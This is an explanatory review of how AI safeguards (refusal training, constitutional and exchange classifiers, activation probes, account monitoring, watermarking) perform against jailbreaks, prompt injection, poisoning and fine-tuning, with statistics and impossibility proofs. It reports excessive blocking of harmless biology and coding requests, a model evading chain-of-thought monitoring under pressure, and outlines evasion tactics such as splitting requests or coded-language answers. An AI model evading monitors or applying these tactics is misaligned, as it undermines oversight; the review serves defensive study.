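# Remaining technical vulnerabilities of general-purpose AI systems after current safety measures

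## The safeguards in use and the weaknesses they leave

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and code, producing images or operating a computer, whereas earlier AI programs each did one job. The term covers both models and systems. A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit its examples. A system is a model together with what a company builds around it, such as a chat window, filters and tools. An agent is a system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter.

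A safeguard is any technical measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists seventeen types of technical safeguard and gives a limitation for each. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth, hoping that one will stop what another misses.

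### One harmful request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The developer's first defence is to filter the training data, removing harmful material before the model learns from it. Filtering seems to work best when a whole field of knowledge is dangerous, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. It probably does little against ransomware, because writing ransomware takes programming skill, which customers pay for the model to have. Filters also make mistakes because the datasets are large and mix many languages, and because whether a page is harmful often depends on context.

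The next safeguard is refusal training. Human raters score the model's answers, and further training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A model that has learned to decline a plain request for ransomware may still comply when the request comes in an unusual form. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

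Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse those too. Many of the examples come from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. For GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new robustness training and regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds still fail. But developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international agenda for safety research, cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use.

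When a user sends a request, a classifier checks it. This is a separate model that judges whether an input, an output or the main model's internal activity is harmful. Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Ransomware is prohibited. A request for help with penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's network with permission, can have the same wording whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief. Anthropic classes penetration testing as "high-risk dual use" and aims to block it too until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.

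Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also turns away more honest users. When a request triggers the classifiers, a weaker model can answer in place of Fable 5, which is less annoying than a refusal. According to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

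If the request gets past the input classifier, the main model starts work on it. One monitor can then check the model's internal activity for signs of harm or deception, and another can check the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Neither monitor is dependable yet. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had, and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers pushed it to.

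An output classifier then checks the answer. It can miss a harmful task that a user has split into steps that each look innocent. The pattern may show only across many requests, so the developer also monitors accounts for signs of misuse over time, and can close an account or tighten the rules for it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This kind of enforcement can also shut out researchers who probe systems to improve them.

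Content marking helps people identify material after it has left the system. It does little against ransomware, but it is useful if the same user asks for a fake recording of a finance director's voice. The developer can place a watermark in the audio, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise the source. It can also attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and edits. Both supply content provenance, meaning information about where content came from and whether AI made or changed it. They don't stop the fraudster from using the recording in a call, but they help others recognise it if the watermark or metadata is still there.

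### What counts as a remaining vulnerability

Attackers can defeat some safeguards, as they defeat refusal training with jailbreaks. A safeguard whose effect nobody has measured is also a vulnerability, because its owner cannot know whether to rely on it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, are an example. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers seldom test how much harm such a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm. This is the most important test for open-weight models, and without it a good score on refusals is little evidence that they are safe.

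Some systems also lack safeguards they need. The same authors judge that established methods, such as fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring, would probably have prevented some recent incidents. They cite commercial providers that lack effective safeguards against "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. More research would not help much in those cases, because the methods already exist and the companies have not applied them.

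### Attackers and what they can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowing what the attacker can access is most useful for judging safeguards, because it determines which ones the attacker must overcome.

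An ordinary user can reach only the input box. A jailbreak typed there has to get past the classifiers, the model's own training and, eventually, account monitoring.

A third party can attack an AI agent without having an account. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or document and waits for an agent to read and follow it. Account monitoring then covers the victim's account, not the attacker.

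In data poisoning, an attacker compromises a model during training by planting material in its training data that teaches it a behaviour the attacker wants, perhaps one that appears only in response to a certain phrase. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model.

Someone who holds a model's weights, whether by downloading an open-weight model or by stealing a closed one, can run the model without classifiers or account monitoring. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and the holder can try to remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on additional data. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such deliberate changes.

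The last attacker needs only the file, not access to the model, to strip a watermark or signed metadata, or to forge them so that the file appears to have a different origin.

### Why repeated tries matter

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, but many studies give the attacker several tries at each harmful request and count the request as broken if any try works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that these studies therefore report the share of requests broken, which rises with the number of tries even if the attack gets no better.

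The arithmetic is short. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Key Update by Bengio and colleagues reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. It calls these attacks prompt injections but defines the term as inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, so the figure doesn't cover only planted instructions. A system could stop 93.3% of single attempts and still be breached by about half of the attackers who try ten times, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.50. To get the ten-try figure down to 1%, its developer would have to cut the chance of success per try from 6.7% to about 0.1%.

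Real tries are not independent, partly because requests differ in difficulty, so the 6.7% is only an illustration. If 6.7% of harmful requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average chance per try would be the same, but trying each request ten or even a thousand times would still succeed for only 6.7% of requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by drawing each request's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that still fail after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the simple formula implies. With α at 0.4, a value they use in one simulation, and β set so that the average chance is 6.7%, about 35% of requests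 succeed within ten tries and about 70% within a hundred, compared with 50% and 99.9% under the simple formula.

The variation also changes how attacks rank. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes random small changes to the text did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than another attack on a single try, but better by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one try can therefore misidentify the more dangerous attack.

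The chance of success also depends on whether an attack is static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning it changes in response to the target's reactions. In an adaptive attack, a failed try can make the next one more likely to work. Account monitoring has the opposite effect, since a user who fails often enough may lose the account before the tenth try. Which effect is stronger depends on the system and on how easily the attacker can open another account.

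The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages that are rare in training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant only that the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They also read the answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. In a separate test, they gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unaltered. All 50 requests counted as successful attacks under the phrase list, and half did under the stricter judge. Even the lower figure is concerning, because no jailbreak was used. Llama 2 is an old and small model, so neither figure carries over to the leading systems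 of 2026.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it has an independent 1% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, it will mark at least one of 100 failed attempts as a success about 63% of the time.

### The state of the evidence

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that progress "has been slow" on worst-case robustness, which is how well a system withstands the best attack anyone can find. They add that safeguards vary in how common, how effective and how well proven in the real world they are. Almost all leading models go through adversarial training, whereas mathematical proofs of safety and tools for interpreting a model's internals have seen little use in products. The Key Update of November 2025 had already called the overall effectiveness of current measures uncertain, partly because the field has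 few shared ways of measuring it.

The research behind the 2026 edition stops before December 2025, and the models have changed since. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor to jailbreaks and prompt injections. The Singapore Consensus, written in July 2026, still found that human experts and automated attacks could consistently bypass the safeguards of leading systems, though developers had greatly increased the effort this takes.

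The Key Update by Bengio and colleagues cites some evidence that breaking safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building them. Despite the apparent conflict, this is probably compatible with the finding that attacks through a model's inputs now take more effort, because the examples of low-resource attacks involve poisoned training data and fine-tuning. It may well have become harder to manipulate a model through its inputs while remaining easy to corrupt or retrain it.

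Researchers draw different lessons from this record. Some think engineers need only make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and they expect layered classifiers and quick repairs to keep making attacks harder. Others argue that no finite set of safeguards can cover everything people might ask of a general-purpose system, so some attack will always get through. They treat a falling success rate as evidence about the attacks testers have tried, but only weak evidence about the rest. Still others expect safeguards to fail sometimes and ask how society can limit the damage and recover. The Singapore Consensus moved in this direction in 2026, when it made societal resilience a separate, fourth part of its research agenda after a year of growing misuse.

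## The view that engineering can make attacks too expensive

Developers and security engineers who hope to make attacks too expensive accept that someone will always find a way past their safeguards. A proof that some successful attack must exist would not refute their view, because an attacker would still have to pay to find it.

If each try costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p tries on average and pays c/p for one success. The attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than c/p. A developer can lower p with better classifiers, or raise c by banning accounts after failed tries. Success is also worth less if the trick that gets past the safeguards makes the model's answers worse.

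Engineers add that serious harm takes many successful steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI expects the attacker's costs to grow exponentially. In biology, it expects attackers to need repeated help with troubleshooting, so refusals and bans would repeatedly disrupt their work.

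Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, modeled a scientific process with N steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the rate their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For twenty steps it is about 0.004%. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because a jailbreak that works at the first step will probably work at the rest, and the attacker has to find it only once. This is why developers put most of their effort into preventing universal jailbreaks and worry less about a single harmful answer.

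### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The defence that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what users may and may not get help with. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. The team made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. They also had a model write new attacks, and they added ordinary conversations so that the classifiers would learn what not to block. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real cases.

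The team trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower estimate later cannot restart it, so during training the team gradually moved from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

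Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

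Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions, and would have counted as universal jailbreaks in a study that required success on only most of them. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had learned to get high scores from the automatic grader with very long answers or harmless-sounding rewordings of the question. One report seemed at first to be a complete success, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

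The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. A lighter version, built to block requests about chemical weapons, raised refusals there by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated attacks of kinds absent from its training data from 86% to under 5%. But the bounty hunters spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the lighter version with the low refusal rate.

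### Cheaper successors

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, narrowed this gap by having people attack systems that seldom refuse. They found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text to get it past the input classifier. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not recognise without seeing the question. Such attacks also reduce the model's performance. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance even less.

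The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 over 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. A weakness counted as serious if a jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so the team put a check that needs less computing in front of it. This check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. In one example, it took about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes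 about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make a decision. It needs 3.5% as much computing as the old pair.

Over roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 tries, testers found one serious weakness in the new system. No jailbreak got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. These results are encouraging, but the counts are small, so the gain in robustness is less well established than the saving in computing. At the old system's rate, 198,000 tries would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

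The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture probably explains little of the fall in the refusal rate.

The classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable models stay active even when a user overcomes the models' refusals, as Anthropic pointed out in a case that SecurityWeek reported. SC Media reported an automated test of Fable 5 in which attackers had 400 turns per task and could rewind whenever the system blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. A public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. Anthropic cautions that most tasks in the automated test were simple, and says it had not yet seen a successful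 jailbreak on more complex, realistic ones. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in its "critical" severity class.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. A fast classifier checks only whether each conversation is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if that type is high-risk. For higher-risk uses of the two larger models, activation classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check determines whether to resume or stop it.

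OpenAI also reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold, mostly with automated systems and sometimes by hand. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) against earlier biology safeguards. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have caught and banned a real attacker along the way. That is plausible, but OpenAI had turned off banning for the test, so nobody measured how soon a ban would have come or how much a second account would have helped.

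Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, whereas the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied made the attacked model much worse at its work. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after repairs, but that result covers only this one attack. AISI, which had inside information about the safeguards, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

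OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports larger changes in the model than in the layers around it. OpenAI tested the model alone, without its classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, separately tested the model with its safeguards in place.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreak prompts refused, model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
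| Severe-risk biology jailbreak prompts refused, model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Requests SecureBio wanted refused, with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests answered in SecureBio's test, with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

The first two rows exaggerate the improvement, because attack programs had written the prompts to beat OpenAI's earlier models. Astra's own scores are more informative. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the model had not simply learned to recognise them. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers in multi-turn conversations.

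Four private firms that could see which safeguard had blocked them found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that elicited help developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI then added mitigations against these jailbreaks.

### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose three layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the same inputs defeat every layer, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add no protection.

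Between these extremes, the stack's miss rate is the first layer's miss rate, multiplied by the share of those misses that the second layer also misses, multiplied by the share of the remainder that gets past the third. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks and each later layer misses half of what reaches it, the stack misses 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%, which is 25 times the figure for independent layers. A layer's miss rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack.

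Sharma and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded as defences were added, using a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. So the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output classifier missed about one in four of those left.

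The figures for GPT-5.6 are less encouraging, because they suggest that its two monitoring checks often miss the same conversations. On a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity conversations, OpenAI's monitoring caught 74.9% from the prompt, 79.8% from the model's response and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the conversation, the prompt check also missed about 96% of the conversations that the response check missed. Independent checks would have caught about 95% overall. In biology, the two checks caught 87.7% and 89.7%, and 94.8% overall, compared with 98.7% if they were independent. There, the prompt check missed about half of what the response check missed. Some overlap is expected because the same monitoring system reads both the prompt and the response.

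Layers that work in different ways should miss fewer of the same attacks, and some evidence suggests they do. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on a set of jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers did. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two.

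All of these measurements use existing attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that beat every layer at once, so the layers may well fail together more often against a determined attacker than they did in these tests. The 0.1% in the example is best treated as a lower bound that real systems are unlikely to reach.

### The cost to legitimate users

An average refusal rate of 0.05% barely affects most honest users, but the refusals fall mainly on biologists, chemists and security researchers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. When it redeployed the model, it added a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

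OpenAI has made similar choices. It says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before launch that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately wanted. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 1% to 4.7%.

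Safeguards seem to block some requests unnecessarily. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added little security.

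Companies also answer the objection with trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company offers as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to organisations that apply to use it for cybersecurity or biomedicine. OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak Blue. Defenders often need a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI reports that with standard access Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for one, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber tasks, so some restrictions remain.

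Trusted access makes strict filters for everyone else easier to justify, because the people those filters hurt most have an alternative. It also gives attackers another target, since stealing a vetted user's account may take less effort than finding a jailbreak. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and individual members must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue. Independent researchers and students who cannot easily prove their credentials will probably still face the strict filters.

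### AI systems that search for attacks

AI already does part of the research behind these defences. Sharma and colleagues used language models to write most kinds of training example, including new attacks. OpenAI has gone further by training a model, GPT-Red, to find new attack strategies over many rounds of self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI then uses the attacks to adversarially train its main models.

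Astra's results suggest that this works, at least for attacks through the model's inputs. The improvement carried over to attack programs that OpenAI had held back from training, and in OpenAI's tests the share of prompt injections that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI changed other parts of Astra's training at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. In these cases AI found the attacks and supplied training data, but it did not invent a new kind of safeguard.

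Better search programs also make the cost of an attack harder to estimate. OpenAI counted about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra, compared with over 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The smaller figure may represent a more thorough search, because it leaves out the computing used by the attacking models and because GPT-Red finds more with the same amount of computing. Attackers will benefit from the same progress if they can build or obtain similar programs. They would still lack OpenAI's view of the monitor's reasoning, and they would have to search against the live service, where any blocked attempt could get their account banned. The protection this gives depends on how quickly companies notice and ban them. OpenAI's system cards describe account enforcement but give no figures for it.

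## The view that no finite set of safeguards can be complete

Engineers who hope to make attacks too expensive already concede that some attack will always work. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that this limit is mathematical, so no later improvement can remove it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev concluded that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

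### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev starts with a policy, the rules a company sets for which prompts its system may process. He writes Γ for the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A "checker" is any mechanism that enforces the policy. Mathematically, it is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

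Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. Gregory Chaitin published a version about the length of computer programs in 1974, and Vassilev adapts Chaitin's version in four steps.

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts. If one of them were the longest, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to it and get a longer prompt that also belongs in Γ.
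2. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of all but finitely many blocked prompts x.
3. Write a program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x. The program then outputs that x. Only the part that stores n grows with n, and it takes about 20 bits when n is a million, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits.
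4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, and the statement about x would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, but the checker can never confirm it for any of them.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the checker's inability to prove a fact about how short a program can output the prompt. A guardrail doesn't need to prove that fact to block the prompt.

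The theorem cannot establish that every system has a jailbreak, because it also applies to a system that refuses everything, which nobody can jailbreak. That system's Γ contains every prompt, and the proof does not require a system to be useful, in the sense of answering harmless prompts.

If Γ contains the prompts that the system ought to block, including those it misses, then the search in step 3 needs a program that can pick out exactly those prompts. That program would be a perfect detector, which the argument is supposed to rule out.

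Vassilev counts statistical classifiers among his checkers because they too are computations. But a classifier blocks a prompt when a score passes a threshold, without proving anything, so a limit on what checkers can prove does not limit what classifiers can block. His version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, relies on the same statement about program length. Such systems have finitely many possible prompts, so a finite list could in principle name every harmful one, though nobody could build it in practice.

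*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's paper and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case of safe behaviour. This would leave some safe behaviour uncertified, but it would not amount to a jailbreak. The proof has a similar gap, because its unprovable statement combines "this case complies with the policy" with "no short program outputs this case", and only the second part is unprovable. If a policy permitted everything, for example, a verifier could easily certify every case.

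### Proofs that require the system to be useful

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a sounder argument for a related conclusion. They call a guard "exact" if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that when a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output breaks it.

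A program can always check whether text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever take some harmful action. To see why, take any program P and write a new program that silently simulates P and takes the harmful action once P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes. A guard that always judged such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

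For an undecidable policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This holds for any guard that a computer can run, including statistical classifiers and language models.

The result has less force in practice. Real systems limit the length of their outputs, and for any such limit an exact guard exists in principle, though no general method can construct one for every limit. A guard can also make infinitely many mistakes but make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate in ordinary use.

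In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a more realistic case in which the prompt filter has limited computing power. The filter must accept harmless prompts and run significantly faster than the model it protects. They prove that for some models no such filter works, provided that time-lock puzzles are secure. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that a computer can recover only after a set amount of work. If a prompt hides a harmful request this way, the model has time to recover it, but the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

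Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in this proof are contrived. Still, commercial classifiers do use far less computing than the models they protect. Monitoring the model's internal activations, as Cunningham and colleagues do with a linear probe, may help because the impossibility results concern filters outside the model.

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such tool can treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe all at once. Safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to the boundary of the unsafe region, so a tool that leaves them all unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly must also leave some boundary prompts unchanged. The result does not cover safety training, output filters or classifiers that simply block prompts.

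### Rewording, splitting and dual use

Some arguments for lasting limits also do not depend on a theorem. Developers can train a model only on attacks that they or their programs have found, but users can reword a request in endless ways. Vassilev lists metaphor, rare dialects, role play and gradual escalation among the ways to make a user's intent ambiguous. Training also makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls such training "support-preserving", meaning that the model can still produce any output it could produce before.

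The experimental results are better than this argument suggests. The tests of Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-6 Astra showed that training protects against more than the attacks it includes. It is hard to say how far this protection extends, because developers can test it only with known attacks that they left out of training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of failures, since a safety claim has to rule those failures out.

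In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) thought that developers would struggle to solve the problem of attacks on models without "severely undermining" the models' capabilities. Developers have since made attacks much harder while making models far more capable, but they have not eliminated attacks. Millière may yet be right about a complete solution.

A user can also split a harmful project into requests that are each harmless. Even a guard that blocks exactly the forbidden answers allows all the responses if none is forbidden on its own. Glukhov and colleagues named these "Mosaic" attacks, and Amer and colleagues exclude them from their analysis.

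Splitting a project into innocent-looking requests weakens the engineers' argument that longer projects are harder to complete because every step needs a jailbreak. If eight steps in the ten-step example from Sharma and colleagues' model look so innocent that the system always answers them, only two need a jailbreak. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of those two then completes the project 36% of the time instead of 0.6%.

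Monitoring whole accounts can catch some users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, but a user can spread the requests over several accounts or companies. Dividing the project and putting the answers back together takes expertise, so splitting probably helps skilled attackers more than novices. Some steps may also be impossible to disguise as harmless requests.

Monitoring the whole project might still not reveal what the user meant to do with it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop everyone except US nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model* reported that the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic said the only concrete case officials had shown was the model going through some source code and fixing bugs, according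 to iDNES.cz's *Vláda USA nařídila Anthropicu pozastavit přístup k modelům Fable 5*. Defenders need this kind of help, but an attacker can use the same list of bugs to break in. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives protested that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

Suppose defenders send 95% of the requests with a certain wording and attackers send the other 5%. A classifier that is given only the wording must treat all these requests the same way. However good it is, it will be wrong about 5% of them if it allows them and 95% if it blocks them. Only knowing who is asking can improve on this, and trusted access provides some of that information.

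In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, Gary Marcus wrote that no guardrail had yet struck an effective balance between being too restrictive and too permissive. He blames language model technology. That seems only partly right for dual-use requests, since a human expert who saw the same words would face the same choice.

### A successful attack may exist but cost too much to find

A defender who knows only that an attack exists knows almost nothing about the risk, because the attack may take too many tries to be practical. Guessing a cipher's 128-bit key, for example, takes more than 10^38 guesses on average. Likewise, if a language model gave each token of a certain harmful 200-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, the answer would appear about once in 10^600 tries.

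Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of all uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker succeeds, and λ is the minimum loss from each success. The impossibility proofs do not determine any of these numbers. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of outputs specify a tolerated error rate against a stated kind of attacker, because no guard can perfectly enforce an absolute ban of this kind.

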